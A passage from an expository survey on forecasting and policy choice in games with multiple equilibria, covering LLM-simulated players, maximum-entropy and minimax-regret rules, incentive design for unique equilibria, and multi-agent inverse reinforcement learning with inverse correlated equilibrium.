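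Another approach predicts choices directly, without a selection rule. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used the language model GPT-4o to simulate players. They began with a game in which two people each request an amount between 11 and 20. Each player receives the amount requested, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. They wrote instructions for the model to reason at different strategic depths and searched for the mixture of instructions whose simulated choices best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They checked the mixture on variants of the game before using it on anything new.

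That check matters because many instructions can fit the same data. Manning and Horton give the example of dividing $20 with another person. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match human offers perfectly, but that instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide, whereas "self-interested but fair" still applies. In their experiments, personas built from historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched one variant but failed on others. An analyst choosing between two selection rules that fit the same market records has the same problem.

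For the main test, Manning and Horton constructed a population of 883,320 new games by varying features such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They had fixed the mixture of instructions months before these games existed. The table shows how much probability the simulated players gave to the actions people took, relative to three alternatives.

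| Alternative | Probability given by the simulated players, relative to the alternative |
|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| GPT-4o without the instructions | 1.54 times |

If equilibrium assigned a person's choice a probability of 20 percent, a ratio of 1.38 would mean that the simulated players assigned it about 28 percent. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Equilibrium appears to have been the strongest of the three alternatives, ahead of the language model alone, so the improvement came from combining the language model with a theory and some human data.

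For the equilibrium forecast, Manning and Horton calculated one symmetric equilibrium for each game, meaning one in which both players use the same strategy. Requiring symmetry leaves only the mixed equilibrium in the entry game with a subsidy of 1, but it would rule out nothing in the stag hunt, where the analyst would still have to choose. The ratio of 1.38 therefore depends on both the assumption that people play an equilibrium and the method of selecting one. Some of the shortfall could come from selecting the wrong equilibrium and some from people not playing any equilibrium. Selection cannot explain the shortfall in the many games, among the 1,500, where each player has a dominant strategy.

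Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result extends to the other games in the population, but not to airline routes or any other game outside it. The result also concerns people's first choice in an unfamiliar game, before they have any history together. A simulated player that predicts first choices well could help an analyst forecast the early reaction to a new policy. But Romero's groups made very different choices at identical payoffs, and predicting those choices would require information about each group's past.

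### What the experimenter does not control

The experimenter sets the monetary payoffs, but players may care about more than money. In Weber's game, a person who chooses 6 when everyone else chooses 7 gives up 10 cents and costs each of the others 20 cents. Someone who enjoys coming out ahead might do this, and then everyone choosing 7 is not an equilibrium. Weber saw effort drop in the last rounds of several sessions and suspected this motive. Devetag suggests boredom as another. Some predictions in the laboratory could therefore still fail because the assumed payoffs are wrong.

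The stakes in these experiments are also small and the histories short. Romero's subjects earned $12.50 on average in 45 minutes, and Cooper and Van Huyck's earned $28.54 in at most an hour and a half. Nearly all were students, and they could not talk to one another. Firms have years to form expectations and much more to lose by testing them, which could make conventions harder to change than in the laboratory. But firms can also hire people to work out which equilibrium would make everyone better off, and can announce their plans, which could make conventions easier to change.

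The coordination experiments are least informative about markets like the entry game, where the firms prefer different equilibria. Payoff dominance does not select an equilibrium there, and no firm has a reason to follow its rival to an equilibrium that is worse for itself. Devetag describes one experiment with such a conflict, in which Marc Knez (1998) moved people from two-player to three-player games. Those who had settled on equal payoffs in pairs were more likely to choose the action that supports equal payoffs among three players, but also more likely to choose the action that supports two players siding against the third.

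## Choosing one prediction or one policy when several equilibria are possible

The experiments do not support using any one selection assumption in every setting, so a forecast often remains a range. But a budget office has to enter one figure for the cost of a subsidy, and an official has to adopt one policy.

### One number from a range

Jun and Pinkse compare four ways to make a single forecast when players know one another's payoffs and use pure strategies. We can apply all four to the subsidized towns from the section on bounds, where 25 percent are contested and firm 2's entry rate lies between 30 and 55 percent.

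The simplest forecast is the midpoint, 42.5 percent, which can't be wrong by more than 12.5 points. But the midpoints for several outcomes may be inconsistent with one another. In the town with three potential entrants, any one of them could be the only firm to enter, so each firm's probability of entry ranges from 0 to 1. The three midpoints of 1/2 add up to 1.5 entrants, but every pure equilibrium has exactly one.

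Another method is to average over possible selection rules. A Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over such rules, and its uniform version makes every way of dividing the contested towns equally likely. Firm 2 gets half of them on average, so the forecast is again 42.5 percent. With three potential entrants, each enters with probability 1/3, so the probabilities sum to one.

The analyst can also update this prior with past records, if equilibria are selected the same way in the counterfactual as in the past. If firm 2 served 8 of 10 contested towns in the past, its expected share becomes (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 75 percent, and the forecast rises to about 49 percent.

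A Dirichlet prior can make a forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose there are 100 contested towns and no past records. If one unknown selection rule governs all of them, firm 2's share has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If the analyst instead gives each town its own independent prior, the standard deviation falls to 5 points without any new information.

The third method is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy. For outcomes with probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*, entropy is

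$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In a single contested town, maximizing entropy gives each firm a probability of 1/2. For a town drawn at random from the whole population, the bounds allow a probability of 1/2 that firm 2 serves it. Entropy is highest at that value, so the forecast is 50 percent.

That forecast implies that firm 2 gets 80 percent of the contested towns, just because firm 1 has more of the other towns. If the analyst instead maximizes the entropy of the selection rule inside the contested towns, the forecast goes back to 42.5 percent. A common objection to maximum entropy is that the answer depends on which distribution the analyst applies it to.

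Under the fourth method, minmax with an entropy constraint, the analyst minimizes the largest possible error but ignores possibilities with too little entropy. For example, if entry rates must be at least as uncertain as a 60/40 split, rates from 40 to 55 percent remain and the forecast is 47.5 percent. The forecast would be 42.5 percent without the constraint and 50 percent under the strictest possible constraint.

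### The case for maximum entropy

Jun and Pinkse conclude that maximum entropy is "the least of several evils". The general argument for it is that it protects against the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, show that maximizing entropy and minimizing the worst expected loss are dual problems. *Computational Rationalization* (2013) proves a result of this kind for forecasts of joint behavior in games, where the forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed outcome.

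With the maximum entropy forecast of 50 percent, this penalty is 1 whichever firm serves a town. With the midpoint forecast of 42.5 percent, it would average 1.04 if firm 2's true rate were 55 percent. But if the penalty is the squared error in the entry rate, the midpoint has the better worst case, because it is off by at most 12.5 points, while a forecast of 50 percent could be 20 points too high. A budget office that pays for each entry would probably prefer the midpoint, while someone quoting odds on individual towns might prefer maximum entropy.

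Golan and Perloff (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Partially Identified Problems*, are more enthusiastic about maximum entropy because it follows from a set of axioms, is quick to compute, and lets the analyst add assumptions one at a time. In their simulations with a six-sided die, it had a smaller maximum error than three other methods in six of seven cases. But they calculated the errors by treating each method in turn as correct, so the result shows that maximum entropy is never very far from the alternatives, not that it is closest to the truth.

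Maximum entropy can also give strange results with mixed equilibria. In a contested town where each firm earns 2 alone and loses 1 if both enter, maximizing the entropy of the outcome puts 81 percent weight on the mixed equilibrium, because firms that randomize are harder to predict. Jun and Pinkse avoid this problem by considering only pure strategies.

*A Predictive Theory of Games* explains that an average over equilibria is usually not an equilibrium, whatever the method. For example, a forecast that each of two firms enters a contested town half the time does not mean that they choose independently. If they did, both would enter a quarter of the time, but they never both enter in either pure equilibrium.

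### Preferring payoffs that make selection matter less

If the payoffs are also uncertain, the analyst can favor the payoff values that make predictions least sensitive to which equilibrium is selected, as Canen and Song suggest. They call the set of these values the locally robust refinement, and measure sensitivity by how fast the average prediction changes as the selection rule changes.

In a two-firm entry game with pure strategies, the rate at which the prediction changes with the selection rule is half the square root of the share of contested markets. Suppose two payoff values fit the data equally well, but 25 percent of towns are contested under the first and 9 percent under the second. The rates are 0.25 and 0.15, so the refinement keeps the second value because its rate is lower. The analyst can compare these rates without knowing the true selection rule, because the prediction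 is a weighted sum of equilibrium outcomes and its rate of change doesn't depend on the starting weights.

Canen and Song refine only the parts of the payoffs that are not of direct interest, such as the effect of market size. They do not refine the effect of competition, so that the wish for a stable forecast does not directly determine the answer to the main question.

The refinement can mislead an official because nothing in the data suggests that the values it keeps are closer to the truth. Suppose the bounds on firm 2's entry rate are 30 to 55 percent under the first value and 38 to 47 percent under the second, and the analyst reports only the second range. If the first value is true and firm 1 takes every contested town, firm 2's actual entry rate will be 30 percent, 8 points below the reported range.

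Canen and Song accept that the size of the refined set does not measure how much the data reveal, and they suggest reporting the refined set alongside the full identified set. They defend the refinement as more transparent than focusing on certain equilibria. That defense is fair if the analyst reports both sets, but an official who sees only the refined set would reasonably assume that the data alone had made it that narrow.

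### Choosing between a gamble and a sure thing

An official can sometimes choose a policy without a forecast. Suppose policy A yields 0 or 10, depending on the equilibrium, and policy B yields 4 for certain. Regret is how much less a policy yields than the best available policy would have.

| | Bad equilibrium under A | Good equilibrium under A | Worst result | Midpoint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
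| **Policy A** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **Policy B** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, selects B. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest regret, and comparing midpoints both select A. If the official could assign a probability to the good equilibrium and cared about the average result, A would be better whenever that probability was above 40 percent.

The worst-case rule treats the bad equilibrium as certain. This makes sense if a result of 0 would be disastrous, but the rule would still select B if A yielded 3.9 or 1,000. The midpoint rule gives the best and worst equilibria equal weight, even if the players have reached the bad one in every similar case.

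Minimax regret suits an official who expects critics to compare the result with what another policy would have achieved. Its weakness is that the choice can depend on policies that the rule would not select. Suppose there is also a policy C, which yields 7 where A would yield 0, and 1 where A would yield 10. The largest regrets are then 7 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. Adding C therefore changes the choice from A to B, even though C is the worst of the three by this measure.

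Golan and Perloff discuss a real decision with the same structure, although the ambiguity comes from missing data rather than multiple equilibria. Judges in Utah confined 11 percent of a group of juvenile offenders, and 23 percent of those confined did not reoffend within two years. Of the other 89 percent, 41 percent did not reoffend in that time. Nobody knows how each group would have done under the other sentence.

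The share of offenders who do not reoffend could be anywhere from 2.5 to 91.5 percent if the state confined everyone, and from 36.5 to 47.5 percent if it confined no one. The state would confine no one under the worst-case rule, but everyone under minimax regret or maximum entropy.

Those two rules favor confinement because so little is known about its outcomes. Maximum entropy fills in the missing outcomes at 50 percent, which is much better than the 23 percent observed under confinement. Golan and Perloff find that both rules reverse their recommendation if the judges assigned sentences at random, since the observed rates are then informative about everyone. An official using either rule on a policy with multiple equilibria should check whether an option looks good only because evidence about it is missing.

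Other rules fall between these extremes. Aryal and Kim (2012), in *A Point Decision For Partially Identified Auction Models*, use a worst-case approach to choose a reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept. *An information–Theoretic approach to partially identified auction models* (2024) proposes a rule with this worst-case choice at one extreme and maximum entropy at the other. A compromise of this kind might ignore any selection rule for policy A that is more lopsided than 70/30. Policy A's worst average result is then 3, and the official chooses B. If the limit is 55/45 instead, that result rises to 4.5, and the official chooses A.

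### When the worst equilibrium is good enough

Sometimes one policy's worst equilibrium is better than the best equilibrium of any other policy, so all these rules lead to the same choice. Wang finds this in data on microfinance in Indian villages, where the policy is which households to target with information about the loans, and a household may be more likely to borrow if its neighbors do.

At each step, Wang's algorithm selects the household that most improves the worst equilibrium. A similar method works for the four shops deciding whether to open in the evening, where only shop A opens in the lowest equilibrium. A subsidy of 0.6 to B more than covers its loss from joining A, and C then opens without a subsidy because it now has two open neighbors. The same subsidy to D would achieve nothing. With the subsidy to B, shops A, B and C open in the only equilibrium.

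In the Indian data, Wang found this kind of mutual reinforcement in 16 of 43 villages. The predicted gain from Wang's allocation over the lender's choice of households ranged from 20 to 270 percent, with an average of 116 percent. Even the worst equilibrium under Wang's allocation was better than the best one under the lender's. These comparisons are predictions from the estimated payoffs, not results from a trial.

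### Paying to remove the bad equilibrium

An official can also design a policy so that only one equilibrium remains, as the subsidy to shop B does. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) studies what this costs an employer who wants a team to work hard but can see only whether the team's project succeeds.

Suppose the project succeeds for certain if both workers make an effort, with probability 1/2 if one does, and with probability 1/4 if neither does. Effort costs a worker 1, and each receives a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. If the other works, working yields *b* − 1 and shirking yields *b*/2, so a worker needs a bonus of at least 2 to work. If the other shirks, working yields *b*/2 − 1 and shirking yields *b*/4, so the bonus must be at least 4.

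With bonuses of 2 each, both working and both shirking are equilibria. The employer can eliminate the shirking equilibrium by paying one worker slightly more than 4, so that she works whatever her colleague does. The colleague knows this and works for slightly more than 2. Guaranteeing that both work therefore raises total bonuses from 4 to about 6.

Whether the unequal bonuses are worth their extra cost depends on the project. If success is worth 20, equal bonuses of 2 each leave the employer with 16 when both work and an average of 4 when both shirk. The unequal bonuses leave 14 for certain. The equal bonuses are better on average only if the chance that both work is above 83 percent.

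The cost of making effort the only equilibrium rises quickly with the size of the team. Suppose each worker who shirks halves the chance of success. With three workers, making effort the only equilibrium takes bonuses of about 8, 4 and 2, compared with 2 each to make it one equilibrium among several. With ten workers, the bonuses total about 2,046, compared with 20.

Winter proves that the cheapest scheme pays every worker differently if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. If the probabilities were instead 1/4, 3/4 and 1, a worker would need a bonus slightly above 4 to join a colleague who was already working. That bonus would also be enough to make her work alone, so guaranteeing that both work would cost nothing extra.

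Under increasing returns, nearly identical workers can receive very different pay. In an example from Winter's (2024) lecture slides, also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, three workers with effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002 receive bonuses of 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) notes that the law or a concern for fairness may rule out such contracts. In the two-worker example, equal public bonuses would have to be slightly above 4 each, for a total slightly above 8.

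*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that an employer can do better by making bonus offers privately. Each worker knows her bonus but not her place in a ranking, and the bonus makes working worthwhile if everyone ranked above her works. Identical workers then receive the same bonus.

In the two-worker example, a worker who thinks she is equally likely to rank first or second expects her effort to raise the chance of success by 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8, so a bonus of about 2.67 is enough. This works only if the workers don't compare offers. If both knew that each had been promised 2.67, it would again be an equilibrium for both to shirk.

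| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both working is one of several equilibria | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Only equilibrium, public bonuses | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Only equilibrium, equal public bonuses | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| Only equilibrium, private offers | 2.67 and 2.67 | 5.33 |
| The second worker sees whether the first works | 1.33 and 2 | 3.33 |

The last row is the cheapest because the second worker will shirk if the first does, which gives the first a strong reason to work. Communication can also lower the cost. If the workers can agree to change their behavior together, bonuses of 2 each are enough, because each worker earns 1 when both work and 0.5 when both shirk.

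### Promises that cost nothing

Much of the cost in Winter's model arises because the employer cannot see which workers exert effort. A government that can see which firms enter a market can make payments depend on what each firm does. In the original entry game, an unconditional subsidy has to exceed 2, firm 2's loss from sharing the market, to guarantee that firm 2 enters. The government could instead promise to pay firm 2 2.1 only if firm 1 also enters. Entry is then profitable for firm 2 whatever firm 1 does, so firm 1 stays out and the government pays nothing.

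This idea is called *k*-implementation. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies it to competing transport operators, using promised payments to make the desired action each operator's best choice regardless of what the others do. The planner does not have to find the equilibria or assume anything about which one the firms will play, but the firms must believe the promise, and the government must be able to pay if firm 1 enters by mistake.

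### Designing for the best or the worst equilibrium

These are all examples of two-level optimization, in which a designer chooses a policy *d* and the players respond with some equilibrium *π* from the set *E*(*d*). If *F* is the designer's payoff, the optimistic and pessimistic versions are

$$\max_d\;\max_{\pi\in E(d)}F(d,\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad\max_d\;\min_{\pi\in E(d)}F(d,\pi)$$

For Winter's employer, the optimistic solution is a bonus of 2 for each worker, and the pessimistic solution is bonuses of about 4 and 2. The pessimistic problem has no exact solution because there is no smallest amount that works. At exactly 4 and 2, there is still an equilibrium in which both workers shirk, but any slightly larger bonuses remove it.

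Economists call the optimistic approach partial implementation and the pessimistic one full or unique implementation. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a Russian research tradition developed a similar distinction between results under a "benevolence hypothesis" and guaranteed results.

The choice matters even for a designer who controls only what the players know. A standard simplification is to tell each player what to do and check that the player would want to obey. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that, in games where players lack some information, this simplification is always without loss only if the designer assumes her preferred equilibrium will occur.

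*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) uses a stricter condition for games where cooperation encourages more cooperation. The designer may need to release information in stages, and each player must be willing to cooperate even under cautious beliefs about how many others will. Winter's unequal bonuses follow the same logic, because the first worker doesn't need to be confident that anyone else will cooperate, and the second needs to be confident only that the first will.

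A design chosen for its best equilibrium can be useless if a different equilibrium occurs. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies a principal who wants information from an agent. The mechanism that works best in her preferred equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which the agent's messages are uninformative, leaving her no better off than if she had no information. She can improve this worst case by committing only partly to how she will use the messages.

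A designer who wants a guaranteed outcome does not always have to settle for a worse one. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies coordination games with two actions in which the designer can release information over time. She stays silent while players choose the action she prefers, and releases carefully chosen public information if they start choosing the other one. This policy makes the best equilibrium she could have hoped for the only equilibrium, and she would still want to release the information if players did start to switch.

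Designing a policy to have a unique equilibrium removes the need to predict selection, but it depends more heavily on the estimated payoffs. Suppose Winter's employer pays 4.1 and 2.1, and effort actually costs 1.1 instead of 1. The second worker prefers to shirk even if the first works, and the first prefers to shirk if the second does, so both shirk in the only equilibrium. If the identified set for the cost of effort runs from 1 to 1.1, the employer needs to pay slightly more than 4.4 and 2.2 to ensure that both work whatever the cost in that set.

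## Predicting multi-agent behavior from rewards inferred by machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards that would explain the recorded behavior of agents such as drivers or bidders. To predict what the same agents would do in a new environment, machine-learning researchers usually put the inferred rewards into a model of that environment, then run an equilibrium solver or let simulated agents learn by trial and error. The program returns one pattern of behavior even if the environment has several equilibria, so the prediction may depend on the program as well as on the rewards.

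### Why a single agent is easier to predict

Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 for arriving on time and has two equally short routes. Its reward does not determine which route it takes, and people living along the routes may care, but the robot earns 5 either way because every optimal strategy earns the maximum. For single agents, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could therefore prove how much data they need to infer a reward that transfers to a new environment, whatever its dynamics.

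With several agents, the same agent can receive different values in different equilibria. In the entry game with a subsidy of 1, firm 1 earns 2 in one pure equilibrium and nothing in the other. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the first fundamental difference between inferring rewards for one agent and for several. Combining strategies from different equilibria can also make agents worse off. The robot can alternate between its two routes without losing reward, but if each firm follows the equilibrium in which it enters, both enter and each loses 1.

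Liu and Lin (2026) explain in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that an analyst who knows a player's payoffs up to a constant can work out that player's best response to any *specified* behavior by the others. The analyst still has to find out how the others will behave.

Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. The predicted actions can still differ between equilibria.

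### How a program selects an equilibrium

In the original entry game, firm 1 earns 2 alone, firm 2 earns 1 alone, and each earns 3 less if both enter. Suppose each simulated firm starts by entering about half the time and repeatedly adjusts this probability in proportion to its expected profit from entering. At first, firm 1 expects to earn 2 − 3/2 = 0.5 from entering, and firm 2 expects 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Firm 1 therefore enters more and more often and firm 2 less and less, so the forecast is that only firm 1 serves the town.

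A careful researcher would repeat the run with other random seeds. If the seeds change the starting probabilities only slightly, all 100 runs will end with only firm 1 entering, although "only firm 2 enters" is also an equilibrium. If the program draws each starting probability evenly between 0 and 1, only firm 1 enters in 7/9 of the runs, or 78 percent. This figure comes from how the program draws its starting points, so it would be a mistake to report it as the chance that firm 1 serves a real town.

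*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four learning algorithms. They reliably reached an equilibrium, and which one they reached depended on the starting point, not the algorithm. The algorithm did matter in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026), which compares solvers on zero-sum games. The solvers all started from the same uniform strategy but settled on different equilibria. Changing the seed had no effect because the solvers use no randomness. Running one of them for longer moved it further from the highest-entropy equilibrium, and biasing the strategy that a solver used as its initial reference also changed the result.

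Researchers can separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the starting weights by giving every algorithm the same starting weights. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) does this for 25 seeds in each of five environments, so any difference at a given seed comes from the algorithm. The comparison shows how the simulation reaches one equilibrium rather than another, but not whether real agents do so in the same way.

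Exploration, in which learners sometimes try actions that look worse, can also favor one equilibrium over another. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 200 and 370, a partner's exploration can hurt a player who takes the risk but not one who plays safe. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a cooperative game in which independent learners who never stop exploring settle on an equilibrium worth 3, although another is worth 4. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the equilibrium worth 3 best withstands a partner's exploration.

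A symmetry restriction is even easier to miss. Engineers often save computing time by training one neural network to control all agents of the same type. If the network receives no input that distinguishes the agents, they all play the same strategy. In the entry game with a subsidy of 1, this restriction leaves only the unstable mixed equilibrium.

### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, by Alexander Peysakhovich, Christian Kroer and Adam Lerer, was an early direct attempt at this problem. It lists three assumptions behind the usual forecast: the agents play an equilibrium before and after the change, only one distribution of preferences fits the data, and the changed game has only one equilibrium. The forecast also requires a correct model of the agents' rewards.

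Their method relaxes all of these at once. For each recorded action, the analyst looks for a preference *θ* that would explain it and an action *a* that the same agent might take in the changed game. Regret is how much an agent could gain by acting differently. A prediction is admissible if, for every agent,

$$\max\{\text{regret of the recorded action given }\theta,\ \text{regret of }a\text{ given }\theta\}\le\varepsilon$$

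The tolerance *ε* allows for small mistakes by the agents and small errors in the reward model. The analyst then chooses an outcome, such as revenue, and reports its lowest value over all admissible predictions as the pessimistic prediction and its highest as the optimistic one. As *ε* approaches zero, these predictions approach the outcome's values in the worst and best equilibria over all preferences that fit the data.

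As the tolerance *ε* grows, the range can widen suddenly. With a subsidy of 2.1 in the entry game, firm 2 would gain 0.1 by joining firm 1, so "only firm 2 enters" is the only equilibrium. But if *ε* is 0.1 or more, "only firm 1 enters" is also admissible, and the predicted probability that firm 2 enters ranges from 0 to 1. Raising *ε* gradually from near zero is therefore worthwhile, because it shows when the range widens.

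Finding the exact range is NP-hard, even with only two data points and one possible preference for each. Peysakhovich and colleagues therefore use a version of fictitious play. Each simulated agent chooses, from the responses with regret of at most *ε*, the one that most lowers the outcome, or most raises it for the optimistic prediction. If the process converges, the result is admissible, and no single agent could make it more extreme with a change that keeps regret strictly below *ε*. But the process may not converge, and a coordinated change by several agents might lead to a more extreme equilibrium that it missed. The reported range can therefore be too narrow, and here too it may depend on where the search started.

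The data were 1,000 simulated bids in a first-price auction with two bidders, whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task was to predict revenue under other formats, such as a second-price auction, where the winner pays the higher of the other bid and any reserve price. Even with *ε* = 0.01, which Peysakhovich and colleagues equate to about 4 percent of the winner's average gain, the range of predicted revenue was far wider than the sampling error.

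A bidder who underbids by Δ loses only about Δ²/2, but revenue falls by Δ if everyone does it. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows Δ to reach √0.02, or about 0.14, which is over 40 percent of the expected revenue of 1/3 in a second-price auction without a reserve. The pessimistic prediction is lower still because it also assumes that bidders overbid in the old auction, so their true values are lower than they seem.

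**School choice.** Three students compete for one place at each of three schools. Each gets a payoff of 5 from their favorite school, 4 from their second favorite and 0 from their least favorite. Suppose that under the Boston mechanism, which assigns as many students as possible to the school they rank first, two students rank school A first and one ranks school B first. All three may prefer A, with one ranking B first to avoid getting 0, or that student may prefer B. Both explanations are consistent with equilibrium.

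Now the district switches to random serial dictatorship, where students choose in a random order and have no reason to lie. If all three prefer A, one more student reports honestly and total welfare stays at 9. If one really prefers B, everyone was already honest, and expected welfare falls from 10 to about 9.67, because the other two sometimes take A and B first. In the paper's simulations, too, the switch may or may not increase honesty, and it tends to lower welfare, though not always. For a switch in the other direction, the simulations predict less honesty and no change in welfare.

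In a social choice example, eleven people each report a number between 0 and 1, and a rule turns the reports into one decision. Honesty is a dominant strategy under both the median rule, which picks the median report, and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which picks the mean and charges people for their effect on others. But a person with extreme views loses very little by misreporting under the median rule, because the report rarely changes the outcome. Under the VCG rule, misreporting also changes what the person pays. An analyst who allows for small mistakes can therefore infer less about preferences from reports of extreme views under the median rule than under the VCG rule.

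In all three examples, much of the range comes from uncertainty about preferences or from small mistakes. With a single *ε*, an analyst would have to fix the preferences and recompute the range to find out how much of it comes from multiple equilibria.

### What reward-transfer tests measure

Researchers often test inferred rewards by changing the environment and computing new strategies for it. In Freihaut and Ramponi's experiment, two agents cross a 3×3 grid to reach different goals. In one altered version, moves upward fail half the time in some cells. Another version adds an obstacle in the middle that bounces agents back. Freihaut and Ramponi compared strategies computed from inferred rewards with behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions without inferring rewards.

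They scored both by the Nash gap, which is the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone. If *V<sup>i</sup>* is agent *i*'s true expected reward and π̂ is the predicted strategy of all agents, the gap is

$$\max_i\ \max_{\pi^i}\ \big[V^i(\pi^i,\hat\pi^{-i})-V^i(\hat\pi)\big]$$

Copying actions still worked reasonably well when moves could fail. With the obstacle, the copied strategy never took agent 1 to its goal, and the gap was as large as possible. Inferred rewards did better in the changed environments, especially with more data. This is good evidence for inferring rewards instead of copying actions, but it does not show that the agents would behave as predicted.

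The gap is zero at every equilibrium, so it does not show which equilibrium agents will play. Suppose two people in the stag hunt will both take the risk. The wrong forecast, that both play safe, has a gap of 0, which is lower than the gap of about 1.7 for the almost exactly right forecast that each takes the risk with probability 99 percent.

Solvers have the same problem. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) runs one algorithm from starting points near each of three equilibria in a model of a very large population. Most runs brought a normalized version of the gap below 0.001, but different starting points could lead to different equilibria. A researcher who saw only the gaps would judge these runs equally successful.

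Inferred rewards can also hide an equilibrium. In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, the data show two hunters who always hunt stag together, which fits rewards of 2 each if both hunt stag, 0 each if they differ, and −1 each if both hunt hare. With these rewards, both hunting hare is not an equilibrium, although it is one in the true game. Even a solver that found every equilibrium would return only one forecast. One safeguard is to estimate all the payoffs that fit the observed play, as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) do in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, and to check whether some of them allow more equilibria.

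Another test evaluates the decisions that the inferred rewards lead to. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, object that the Nash gap holds the other agents' behavior fixed, whereas real agents may react to a change. They study a leader that commits to a plan before a follower responds, such as a ranger service planning patrols against a poacher. They measure how much the leader loses by planning with the inferred rewards instead of the true ones.

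One method for planning anti-poaching patrols varies the patrols to learn more from the poacher's responses. There is a proof that watching the poacher respond to a single patrol plan may not be enough to find a good one, even with unlimited data. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat the alternatives. Equilibrium selection does not arise because the poacher is the only follower and has a unique response to each plan in the model. If several gangs of poachers competed with one another, the same patrol plan could lead to several equilibria.

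### Inverse correlated equilibrium

To test which equilibrium a method predicts, a researcher can score the probability it gave to what the agents actually did. *Computational Rationalization*, which Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Andrew Bagnell first published in 2011, uses this kind of score. The analyst knows what might matter to the agents, such as travel time and fuel for drivers, but not how much weight *w* they give to each. The method requires that the predicted behavior *σ̂* leave no more regret than the observed behavior *σ* under every possible weighting:

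$$\max_f\, r_f(\hat\sigma\mid w)\;\le\;\max_f\, r_f(\sigma\mid w)\quad\text{for all }w$$

Here *f* is a deviation, such as "take the highway whenever told to take the back road", and *r<sub>f</sub>* is what an agent would gain from it on average. If the observed behavior was a correlated equilibrium under the true weights, the prediction is too. The conditions are equivalent to a set of linear constraints, and the predictions that satisfy them form a set called the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. The method chooses the distribution in this set with the highest entropy.

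There is always exactly one maximum-entropy distribution, because averaging two different distributions with equal entropy would produce one with higher entropy. But this uniqueness comes from the forecaster's rule. The paper acknowledges that its assumption treats agents as indifferent between correlated equilibria. It suggests adding a constraint that keeps each agent's payoff the same as in the data, which helps if the agents had reached an unusually good equilibrium.

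The entry game with a subsidy of 1 shows what the rule can predict. If the analyst knows the payoffs, the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy is:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only firm 1 enters | 30% |
| Only firm 2 enters | 30% |
| Both enter | 26% |
| Neither enters | 15% |

About 41 percent of the probability goes to outcomes that never occur in a pure equilibrium. This protects a forecaster who would lose heavily if an outcome they had called impossible occurred. But an official who used the table to estimate how many towns would have no service could be badly misled.

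To predict behavior in a changed game, the method assumes that behavior with low regret in the old game will also have low regret in the new one. Waugh and colleagues tested this on seven simulated drivers, each choosing among four routes home. The drivers' original behavior was close to the correlated equilibrium with the highest total welfare. The table shows the prediction error in four changed games. Uniform guessing has an error of about 6.8, and a forecaster who knew the true behavior would have an error of about 2.7.

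| Change | Logistic regression | Inverse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The method did well even though its rule does not favor equilibria with high welfare. It did worst when an eighth driver joined. Because the drivers were simulated, the experiment does not show whether real drivers would settle on a new equilibrium in the same way as before.

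They also tested the method on real data from six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties, but did not test predictions for a changed game. The method reduced error by 6.3 percent relative to a forecast that ignored each county's characteristics, compared with 2.6 percent for logistic regression and 4.3 percent for a method that treated each chain as a lone decision maker. All three methods predicted equally well whether any chain would open or close a hotel, so the gain came entirely from predicting which chain would act. Equilibria of entry games also tend to differ most in which firm acts.

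### When entropy makes the equilibrium unique

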